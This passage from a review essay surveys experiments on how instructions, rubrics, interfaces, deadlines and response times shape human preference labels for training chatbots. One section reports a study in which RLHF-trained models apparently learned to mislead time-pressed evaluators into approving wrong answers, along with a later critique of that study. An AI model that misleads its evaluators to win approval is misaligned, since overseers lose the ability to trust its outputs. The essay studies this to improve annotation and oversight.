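In preference annotation, the explanation of what the labels are for is as much a part of the instrument as the buttons. An annotator might personally enjoy answer A, the warm reply without the warning, but choose B because she thinks a chatbot ought to warn people. Treiman and colleagues treat such shifts as a source of bias. That is right when the labels are meant to predict what users will prefer, since users are not thinking about training. But when the labels are meant to help decide how a chatbot should behave, the annotator's concern for other people is welcome. The experiments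 can't show how large the effect is for chatbot replies, because players gave up money when they rejected an offer, and an annotator gives up nothing by choosing B.

### Longer instructions, pictures and examples

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. Most also expected detailed text in the instructions to improve their labels.

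The researchers then tested three versions of the instructions with 156 professionals and 708 crowdworkers, who outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images. One group received a minimal description, another received a longer text with more detail, counterexamples and unusual cases, and a third received the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference. With pictures added, the odds of a severe error, such as missing the instrument entirely, were 0.37 times those with the minimal description. Most of the improvement came on difficult images.

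The choice of annotators mattered even more than the instructions. Under the same conditions, professionals' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers. The two groups differed in experience, hours and pay arrangements, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between annotators in a hate speech experiment reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). One group gave their own views on whether posts were hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on kappa, a measure with the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. A second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and their agreement was 0.78. A third group answered the same question with just a short definition, and their agreement was 0.15. Asking about "criteria"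 evidently had little effect without the detailed guidelines.

One experiment measured accuracy and the other measured agreement, but a plausible explanation fits both. Most people know roughly what a surgical instrument looks like, so a longer description tells them little, while a picture helps them recognise one in poor light. People have different ideas of hate speech, and guidelines can settle the cases on which they differ. If this is right, the length of an instruction matters less than whether it answers a question that annotators would otherwise answer differently. For the tablets pair, one sentence about the danger of stopping suddenly might help annotators more than a page on the meaning of helpfulness. None of these experiments varied how difficult the instructions were to read.

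Annotators can pick up unintended wording patterns from the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets whose test questions crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a wording pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name in much the same words, and so did almost 60% of the workers' questions.

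Parmar and colleagues tested whether some question wordings are common simply because they suit the task. They had ten graduate students write questions, with or without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions about the duration of events when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. For questions about who or what a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The wordings therefore suited the tasks to some degree, but the examples made them much more common. With only ten participants, the exact percentages are unreliable.

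The habit also affected models. Smaller models trained only on questions with the common pattern scored an average of 55.9 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to four points. A developer who tested only on questions with the pattern would have overestimated the model's performance.

People have more opportunity to copy an example when writing a question than when choosing between two answers, so the result may not fully apply to preference labels. But Anthropic's expanded guidance also taught workers through examples of good and terrible replies. If the good replies in such a guide all happen to be long, annotators may learn to prefer length. Adding more examples may not fix this, since some of the datasets that amplified a pattern most had many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different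 random sample from a varied pool of examples. A preference project could also include example pairs in which the shorter reply is better.

### Practice with hard choices

Annotators may become more consistent with practice even when nobody tells them which answers are right. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) tested this with annoying sounds, which most people have never had to compare. In the study, 84 students weighed a sound's loudness and length against the points they would earn for listening to it, and these points counted towards their pay.

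One group began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one option was as loud and as long as the other but paid less. The fourth made hard choices between, for example, a louder sound and a longer one. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and rated the sounds. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted the person's later ratings.

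The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. But the three groups without hard practice became more consistent over the 45 choices, while the group with hard practice showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely think this group had already worked out its tradeoffs. Easy practice made people surer of their choices than hard practice did, but it did not make them more consistent. An annotation project that has people practice on obvious pairs may likewise make them more confident without making them more consistent.

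In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Choices contradicted the ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random picks would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the early choices were hardly better than guesses. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, which could have increased agreement even if practice had no effect.

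These results support some unpaid-for-training practice on hard pairs, at least as a cheap precaution.

In this kind of practice, annotators get no feedback and have to settle the tradeoffs themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead corrected their trainees until they followed a rule the researchers had chosen. Both methods can make labels more consistent.

### Measured and manufactured agreement

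Detailed guidelines raised agreement about hate speech from 0.20 to 0.78, but the annotators were applying a belief that the guidelines specified rather than coming to share one. Training annotators to fit a preference model is open to the same objection. Their labels become more consistent because they follow the rule, and a developer may mistake that consistency for evidence of what they value.

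After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). In the van game, the average was 6.3 for the regret group and 4.2 for the partial return group. Both groups followed their rule on about 75% of pairs, so no one could tell from the labels alone which group agreed more with its rule. In the spaceship game, the partial return group agreed with its rule less than the regret group did (4.8 against 6.6) but followed its rule more often.

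Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that training changes only how a person uses her underlying reward to make a choice, and that they do not try to change what she values. They also consider whether trainees had just learned the point values better. If so, a single group's choices should have fitted both partial return and regret best. In the main experiments, however, each rule best fitted the choices of the group that the researchers had steered towards it.

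The reply is convincing for the game because the researchers set the values, and a coin was worth one point both before and after the training. It can also hold for annotators with a settled standard. Suppose an annotator firmly believes that a patient's health matters more than a pleasant tone, but has been choosing responses on first impressions. Training her to think about what the patient will do next helps her express a view she already holds. The same is true of annotators who apply a developer's written policy, since the policy stays the same while they learn to use it.

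An annotator who has never decided how much warmth should matter in medical advice has no earlier preference for training to leave unchanged. The man enjoys answer A's warmth as he reads it, while any harm from the missing warning comes later. Training her to judge immediate outcomes would favour A, and training her to judge the quality of the decision would favour B. Either way, the training determines how much weight she gives to warmth.

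Choices alone cannot show whether annotators' values have changed or only how they report them. Someone who prefers the direct path over the detour may value the coin at one point and judge by regret, or value it at minus one point and judge by partial return. The researchers could rule out the second explanation because they had set the coin's value themselves. With real annotators, whose values are unknown, either change can produce the same labels.

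Labels from untrained annotators are not neutral either, which is a good reason to choose the training deliberately. But labels collected after training still don't measure what annotators thought beforehand. This matters little when annotators apply company policy, and most when they are supposed to show what a community thinks, because training them towards one answer then destroys the information the project is meant to collect.

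A project could test how much of its annotators' preferences comes from their training by teaching two groups different but defensible rules and leaving a third group untrained. Some time later, all three groups would answer a plain question about the same new pairs. If they largely agreed, the training had probably not replaced their views. If each trained group still followed its own rule, the developer would have good reason to think that the training had created the preference, or at least a habit. The untrained group is essential because of the persistence that Treiman and colleagues found.

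Developers can also avoid training all annotators to follow a single rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different preference models, because each set contains information the other lacks. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. For the tablets pair, the developer could ask annotators which reply the man would be happier to read today and, separately, which would leave him better off in a month. The developer would then have to decide openly how much weight to give each answer.

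## Experiments on attribute rubrics and on breaking answers into parts

A developer who asks two questions about a pair of replies, such as which would please the user today and which would leave him better off in a month, has to combine the answers. An attribute rubric makes the method explicit. Annotators score each reply on a list of named criteria, and a set of weights turns the scores into a total. Anyone can see from the weights how much warmth makes up for a missing warning, and object if the amount seems wrong.

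### Why decision analysts distrust overall judgements

Gregory and colleagues point out that decision research supports the view that people judge the parts of a thing better than the whole. Economists who valued lakes and forests usually assumed the opposite, that people can judge what the whole is worth but can't divide that value among its parts. Decision researchers found that people simplify more as the thing they are judging gets more complicated. In 1977 Dawes reviewed this work, along with evidence that adding up people's judgements of the parts gives accurate predictions where the value of the whole is known. He recommended trusting the judgements of the parts more than the overall judgement.

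Overall scores for chatbot answers also seem to give little weight to some parts of an answer's quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. The answers came from 2023 models, which made more mistakes than current ones, but the study is about how people react to mistakes when they occur.

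The overall raters seem likely to have missed the factual errors, because only the error checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. If so, a separate question about facts adds information the raters lacked. But the raters may have seen the errors and not minded. In that case, weighting accuracy heavily overrules their preference, and the developer needs a reason to do that.

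### Weights for the two answers about tablets

Suppose clinicians and annotators score the two replies about blood pressure tablets from 0 to 100 on correctness, completeness and tone. Answer A, the warm reply, scores only 40 for correctness because it leaves the man with a false idea of what he can safely do. Completeness measures how much useful background a reply gives, such as A's advice on diet and exercise.

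| | Correctness | Completeness | Tone | Total with equal weights | Total with swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40 | 90 | 90 | 73.3 | 58.75 |
| Answer B | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60.0 | 73.75 |

With equal weights, A wins easily. To set swing weights, the developer imagines a reply that is as bad as possible on all three criteria and asks which one to raise to its best level first. Suppose the choice is correctness, which gets 100 points. Raising completeness from worst to best seems 40% as valuable, and raising tone 20% as valuable, so they get 40 and 20. Dividing by the sum of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and B wins:

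A = 0.625 × 40 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.125 × 90 = 58.75

B = 0.625 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.125 × 40 = 73.75

The developer can now check how much the result depends on the weights. If completeness and tone keep their 40 and 20 points, B stays ahead as long as correctness gets more than 52. A panel that can't agree whether to give correctness 70 points or 100 therefore doesn't need to settle the question to rank this pair.

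The decimals suggest more precision than the scores have. If each of the six scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, B's lead of 15 has a standard error of almost 10, and A would come out ahead about 6% of the time. The scores are precise enough to conclude that B is better, but not to treat the 15-point lead as a measurement.

The definitions of the criteria matter as much as the weights, and the people who write the definitions might decide a result without noticing. Suppose the rubric counted the missing warning under completeness because everything A says is true. A might then score 90 for correctness and 40 for completeness. With the same swing weights, its total would be 77.5, and A would win.

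### When the range of answers changes

A swing weight measures the value of going from the worst level to the best, so it is valid only for that range. Suppose the developer switches to a better model, which rewrites A with a slightly vague warning. The new A scores 80 for correctness on the original scale, against 90 for B. All the replies are now fairly safe, so someone stretches the scale to show the differences more clearly, making the old 80 a 0 and the old 90 a 100.

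| Correctness scale | Points for correctness | Rewritten A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 83.75 | 73.75 |
| Stretched | 100 | 33.75 | 80.0 |
| Stretched | 10 | 77.1 | 54.3 |

On the original scale, the rewritten A should win, because it is much warmer and fuller than B and only a little less correct. The stretched scale covers a tenth of the old range. If correctness keeps its 100 points, B wins, because a small difference now counts as much as the difference between dangerous and perfect advice did before. Correctness should therefore get a tenth of those points. People usually make this adjustment too small.

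Annotators can also stretch a scale by accident. After a week of seeing only safe replies, they may start to give the vaguest ones the lowest score. Gregory and colleagues would set the range at the start, make it wide enough for every reasonably possible outcome, and keep it fixed. For annotation, this could mean showing a dangerous reply as an example of the lowest correctness score throughout the project, even after the model has stopped producing such replies.

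Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. The tablets pair breaks this assumption. Warmth improves a sound reply, but it may make the man more likely to follow a dangerous one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, deal with this problem in a search assistant for the social media platform RedNote. They score some criteria, such as factual accuracy, as bottom-line requirements, and combine the rest in an average with weights that experts set. Leaving out a small correction that keeps training stable, the reward is:

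reward = (geometric mean of the bottom-line scores) × (weighted average of the other scores)

If correctness is the only bottom-line requirement, and completeness still counts twice as much as tone, A gets 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and B gets 0.90 × 0.47 = 0.42. B wins, but A would win if the rubric had two more bottom-line requirements that both replies met perfectly, such as correct formatting. The geometric mean would then reduce the effect of A's low correctness score, giving A 0.66 and B 0.45. To prevent this, the rubric has to give a serious fault a score near zero. The bottom-line criteria of Wu and colleagues have that effect because they are mostly pass or fail.

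### Halo effects between attributes

A rubric is only useful if people can judge the attributes separately. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for cases where an impression of one attribute, or of the whole, affects how people judge the other attributes.

Hosking and colleagues found such an effect by accident while checking whether annotators were paying attention. They sometimes paired a model's answer with one that the same model had written to a different request. Annotators correctly marked the misplaced answer down for being off topic, but they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, although being off topic doesn't make an answer false or inconsistent. The instructions had told them that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality. Repetition and formatting scores didn't suffer, so the halo effect applied to only some criteria.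 The researchers suspect that annotators formed a first impression and then looked for errors that fitted it.

Confident wording had a similar influence. In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the wording was assertive. They also marked cautious answers as wrong more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. One weakness is that the researchers alone judged the true error rate and knew what they were testing, but the pattern is hard to explain without some effect of tone on judgements of fact.

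A halo effect could easily cancel the effect of the swing weights. B leads by 15 points and correctness has a weight of 0.625, so A ties B if its correctness score rises by 24, from 40 to 64. An annotator who trusts A because it sounds kind and knowledgeable could make that mistake even when scoring tone and correctness separately.

The most direct remedy is to have different people score different attributes, with clinicians judging correctness and patients judging tone. An answer's tone can still sway a clinician, but one person's first impression no longer shapes all three scores. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and training, but expect these to help only partly.

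Rating the criteria also affects the overall judgement. Annotators who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. This helps developers who want considered judgements, but those who want to predict users' ratings should collect the overall score first or from other people, since users don't work through a checklist.

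Checking a pair of answers for errors cost 60 pence in the study, twice the 30 pence paid for rating a pair overall.

### Splitting answers into claims

Another approach is to divide the replies into short statements for annotators to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an annotation screen that does this. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping the original wording where it can. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines, each labelled with a keyword, connect similar claims in the two replies. Annotators can still read the full text and can switch the claims off.

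In the tablets pair, B's claim that stopping suddenly can be dangerous would not be linked to any claim in A, so the annotator could see that A omits it. On an ordinary screen, the annotator would have to notice the omission unaided. If both replies left out the warning, however, there would be no claim to link, and the screen would not show that anything was missing.

The researchers tested the screen with 160 people from Prolific. Each person chose the more helpful reply in ten pairs, five on an ordinary screen and five with the claims. Accuracy was 61.6% on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with the claims, but judgements took an average of 18 seconds longer with the claims. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out participants who said they were completely certain. This fits an older finding that dividing a judgement into parts helps most when people are unsure.

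"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in Anthropic's public dataset, which were treated as ground truth. Crowdworkers had produced those labels on an ordinary side-by-side screen. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers, so the labels are an unreliable standard of quality. If the earlier worker had preferred A, a participant who noticed the missing warning because of the claims and switched to B would count as less accurate.

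Careless clicking would pull agreement towards 50%, so the rise in agreement suggests that the claims made people's choices less random. Shi and colleagues also report that choices moved closer to the consensus. But the experiment can't show whether people noticed more of what matters or just relied on the same obvious features as the earlier workers. A better test would use pairs in which specialists know of a serious fault, but the researchers had removed pairs that needed professional knowledge. Only ten pairs were left, so a different selection could have given a larger or smaller gain.

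A follow-up with 36 people tested which feature helped. Agreement with the old labels was 66.7% on the full screen, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from 108 judgements, far too few to tell such close results apart.

The researchers say the method suits factual comparisons but not judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that a reader of the claims could miss the overall impression of the text. In the tablets example, A's congratulations might appear as one or more pale, irrelevant claims. That could reduce the halo effect on correctness, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a worried patient likes the reply. The relevance model also determines what annotators see first, and it was not instructed to account for safety. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) later compared six feedback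 interfaces and listed no other that splits text into claims, so for now the evidence comes largely from this one experiment.

### Showing people the attribute levels beforehand

Drawing attention to the parts can take much less work. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, told students what kinds of features the options might have before showing them the options. Students choosing a backpack, for example, read that packs can be canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber and that padding varies in thickness, but not which pack had which features. The researchers expected students to form small opinions, such as "I like nylon", that would make them harder to sway later.

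Each study then changed something that shouldn't matter. In the first, the pages showed pictures of either clouds or dollar bills. In the second, students had two holiday bookings and circled either the one to keep or the one to cancel. The last two studies added a third hotel that was plainly worse than one of the original two, which usually makes that original hotel more popular. In the final study, students wrote their own list of features instead of reading one.

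| Study | Share measured | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds, then dollar bills (68 students) | Chose the cheaper backpack | 11% → 47% | 29% → 7% |
| Keep, then cancel (204) | Preferred the destination without extremes | 64% → 44% | 64% → 60% |
| Two hotels, then three (105) | Chose the hotel that beat the third | 55% → 79% | 82% → 75% |
| Two hotels, then three, own list (169) | Chose the hotel that beat the third | 56% → 76% | 58% → 61% |

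In every study, the irrelevant change had a significant effect on students without a list and no significant effect on those with one. That comparison slightly overstates the list's benefit, because a real effect can miss significance in a small group. A direct test between the two groups' effects shows a clear difference only for the backpacks. Each of the other three differences could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction, and together they are good evidence that a list reduces the effect of irrelevant changes.

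In the third study, when only two hotels were on offer, 55% of students without a list chose the one that beats the missing third hotel, compared with 82% of those with a list. The list protected students from one influence but seems to have introduced another. Carlson and Bond say they can't tell whether the preferences they obtained were "better" in an absolute sense. When students wrote their own lists, the corresponding shares were 56% and 58%, so a list in people's own words may influence their choices less.

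Before an annotator sees any replies about medicines, the screen could show her that some mention the dangers of stopping a medicine and others don't, and that some are warm and others brisk. This takes a few seconds per type of request. Writing her own list would keep the developer's priorities out of it, but she would leave out rebound hypertension if she had never heard of it. The students knew about hotels, and the researchers limit self-written lists to familiar choices.

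### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics in 2025 and 2026 are often checklists written for a single request, which an AI judge then applies to any number of answers. People no longer score every answer, but someone has to write a new checklist for every request. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses two collections of such checklists.

 

Annotators wrote the criteria for everyday requests, and specialists wrote them for problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The 2025 paper reports averages of 10.4 criteria per everyday request and 18.0 per specialist problem. Each criterion has a weight and a yes-or-no answer, and the writers had to avoid overlap between criteria.

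Overlaps matter because a quality covered by several criteria gets more weight in the score, even if nobody intended that. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) scores an answer by the share of a user's criteria that it meets, so each criterion counts equally. If a list had three criteria about tone and one about safety, tone would count three times as much as safety.

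Members of the public can write criteria too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI built with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to a contested request, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests with about 15 criteria each.

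Letting participants add criteria is a sensible way to catch what a rubric leaves out, but the scoring rule gives these additions less influence. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and a written-in criterion has only one rater, the person who added it. Suppose a nurse adds "warns about stopping tablets suddenly" and rates it 10, which gives it a weight of 10. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion about friendliness an average of 6, its weight is 12. The nurse's criterion gets less weight because nobody else could rate it. A second round in which other participants rate the additions would fix this.

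Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it. The full dataset preserves such conflicts. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion requires relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

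The developer still makes the final decision. In related work with over 1,000 people, OpenAI adopted some of the changes to its Model Spec that public input suggested, deferred some, and declined others for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's views but had no authority to decide.

### Whether rubric scores predict overall judgements

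To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, some of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of the participants' combined rankings for about 75% of pairs.

The gap between these figures is natural when people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one answer, a rubric that picks it will match the majority preference but disagree with the other 35% of people, and no single set of weights can agree with more of them.

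The short version, which only counts how many of its criteria an answer meets, did as well as the full one with its elaborate weights (76% and 75%). Weights may still be important, because participants' ratings had already determined which criteria were kept. They matter most when a good score on one attribute comes with a bad score on another, as with the tablets.

Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as the reasons behind people's preferences.

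The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the criteria help to predict those preferences. Participants ranked the answers before rating the criteria, so they may have given some ratings to justify a choice they had already made. Asking half the participants for criteria before they saw any answers would show how much this matters.

The other evidence on whether attribute ratings predict choices is also limited. Helpfulness ratings tracked choices well in HelpSteer2-Preference, but helpfulness is itself close to an overall judgement, so this result is weak evidence about narrower attributes such as correctness.

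Some developers now build agreement with overall choices into the rubric. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model propose criteria that explain why people preferred one answer to another, and keeps only those that reproduce the human labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) needs just 70 labelled pairs to produce about 60 criteria, which it groups under five headings. Deriving criteria this way is far cheaper than paying specialists, and it makes sense for predicting what people will choose. It is a poor way to help people reach a considered judgement, because it treats the judgements that decision analysts wanted to correct as the standard. If most annotators chose A because they didn't know about the danger, the filter would throw out a criterion that penalised the missing warning.

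*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from the preferences of a single AI judge instead of human annotators. These criteria come close to human-written rubrics on one benchmark, but they inherit any biases the judge has.

For matters of taste, overall choices may be a better guide than written criteria. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens. The judges agreed only slightly (Krippendorff's alpha 0.25). Their written reasons mentioned many of the same things, such as colour and simplicity, but they wanted different colours and disagreed about what mattered most. The researchers then built a system that learned a new user's taste from eight choices. In a test with 12 new users, people preferred its screens to screens based on their own written descriptions of what they liked. The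 test was small and used pictures of screens, not text, but tone may be similar, since a patient can recognise a reassuring reply without being able to write down what makes it reassuring.

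## Evidence on time limits, response times and pay

Careful judgement takes time and money. Splitting replies into claims added 18 seconds to each judgement, and checking answers for errors cost twice as much as rating them overall. Managers with a fixed budget therefore have a reason to hurry annotators, and their software probably logs how long each label took.

An annotator who picks an answer after twelve seconds may have faced a fifteen-second limit, had a strong preference, or wanted to finish quickly because the project pays by the item. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know how deadlines affect judgements, what can be inferred from response times, and how pay affects the way annotators work.

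### How people choose under a deadline

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from studying how people choose among gambles. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) had 16 students make 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible payoffs. The screen hid every payoff and probability behind a box, which opened only while the student pointed at it, so the researchers could record what each student looked at and for how long. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. Ten other students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

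| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second group) | 25 seconds (second group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, counting repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds spent looking | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Students with 15 seconds and students with 25 seconds both looked at less information and went through it faster. Those with 15 seconds also concentrated more on the most likely outcome, and there were signs that they more often compared all the gambles on a single outcome instead of working out what one whole gamble was worth. Students with 25 seconds showed no such change in method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then narrow their attention, and switch to a simpler rule only if that is not enough. This order is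 a hypothesis, since it comes from comparing two small groups.

When time is short, a simpler decision rule can be more accurate than a thorough one. A computer simulation applied ten decision rules to thousands of problems and limited the number of mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. The most thorough rule multiplies every attribute by its weight and adds up the results. In one setting, its accuracy fell from 1 to about 0.2 under the tightest limit, where 0 is what random choice would achieve. Another rule drops every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then moves to the next attribute. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. The thorough rule often ran out of time before reaching all the options.

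The students' overall accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48 under the 15-second limit, but by the second half of the session they did about as well as without a limit. If annotators adapt in the same way, a project's worst labels are likely to come just after it introduces a new limit.

However, the boxes had labels, so the students knew where to look for each probability and payoff. A chatbot's reply has no label showing where it covers safety, so an annotator must read all of A to be sure it lacks a warning. With a few seconds left, she may judge by what she can see at a glance, such as length and a friendly opening. A deadline might do much less harm if the screen pointed her to the passage on safety.

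### Deadlines and written answers

Studies of written material also suggest that people judge better with more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than people with too little. But extra time did not help everyone equally. Among those with sufficient time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. Those with a model may have relied on it instead of checking the sources. Annotators who have plenty of time and access to a chatbot might do the same.

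*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of time-limited judgements of model outputs, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved wrong answers more often, although the models were barely more accurate.

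In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

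Even without the bugs, the study could not have measured the effect of a deadline, because every evaluator had one. The limit looks very tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would require about five times the normal reading speed. Even before RLHF, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers about these passages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Lack of time is the obvious explanation, but confirming it would require a second group with no limit.

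None of these studies gave annotators different amounts of time to choose between the same two chatbot replies. They therefore leave several common claims about preference labels untested:

- that a shorter limit changes which reply wins;
- that it favours longer or warmer replies;
- that annotators adapt to a limit with practice.

If a deadline only makes annotators more careless, a 70% majority shrinks towards 50%, and the developer can still find the winner by collecting more labels. But if the deadline makes them give more weight to tone, as the first claim holds, a win for B, the curt reply with the warning, can turn into a win for A, and more labels will not correct that. A project could distinguish the two effects by randomly giving annotators 20 seconds, two minutes or no limit on pairs like this one and counting how often each group picks the reply with the warning.

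### Using response times to measure strength of preference

Response times might show how strong a preference is, because people tend to take longer over close calls.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, explains why. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence while deciding. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards one option, faster if the preference is stronger, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. When the preference is weak, the total takes longer to reach a threshold, and noise may determine which one it reaches.

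Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version with thresholds at +½ and −½. Let d be r(A) − r(B), the difference between the two scores. Let z be +1 when someone chooses A and −1 when she chooses B, and let t be the time she takes. Then:

average z = tanh(d / 2)

average t = tanh(d / 2) / (2d)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. Dividing the first line by the second removes tanh and leaves the strength of preference:

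d = average z / (2 × average t)

The table shows what this implies if an evenly matched pair takes 60 seconds to decide.

| r(A) − r(B) | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 seconds |
| 0.85 | 70% | 57 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 36 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20 seconds |

Under this model, response times are of little use for contested pairs. A group in which 70% agree decides only three seconds faster than an evenly split group, and ordinary variation would hide that difference. Response times are more useful for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. A developer would need well over a hundred labels on each pair to tell a 95% majority from a 99.8% one, but the average response time falls by almost half between the two.

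Sun and colleagues studied how a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. For a simplified version of the networks behind language models, they prove that choices alone can leave a permanent error when the new person differs from those in the training data. Adding response times removes this error. In a simulation, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% for unfamiliar people. However, they generated those times with the drift-diffusion model itself.

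They also used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from people it had not seen before, the model predicted their other choices with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them. This is encouraging, but choosing between two foods takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot replies.

The proof also relies on averages over many people with the same preferences, but most projects collect only a few labels per pair. A project with enough labels for a reliable average time could already estimate the strength of preference from the share of annotators who chose A.

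### Why the signal was weak in real annotation data

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than her slower choices on similar items. They rank each annotator's choices by speed and train the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was faster. With simulated response times, this method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data.

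Real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four judgements per pair. This was true even when the choices were grouped by annotator and text length. Agreement among the four annotators worked much better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

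Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation form caused the result. Workers also rated separate qualities and justified their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Times recorded on a simpler form could therefore still provide a useful signal.

In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) trained people to use specific decision rules and predicted their response times well from the number of mental steps, such as reading, adding and comparing. A slow choice may therefore mean that the text was long or the annotator was thorough.

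For example, suppose an annotator reads 240 words a minute. She takes 200 seconds to read two 400-word essays and another 10 to make an easy choice between them. She then takes 20 seconds to read two 40-word replies and another 40 to make a hard choice. The totals are 210 and 60 seconds, so software that uses total time to estimate difficulty would rate the easy choice as the harder one.

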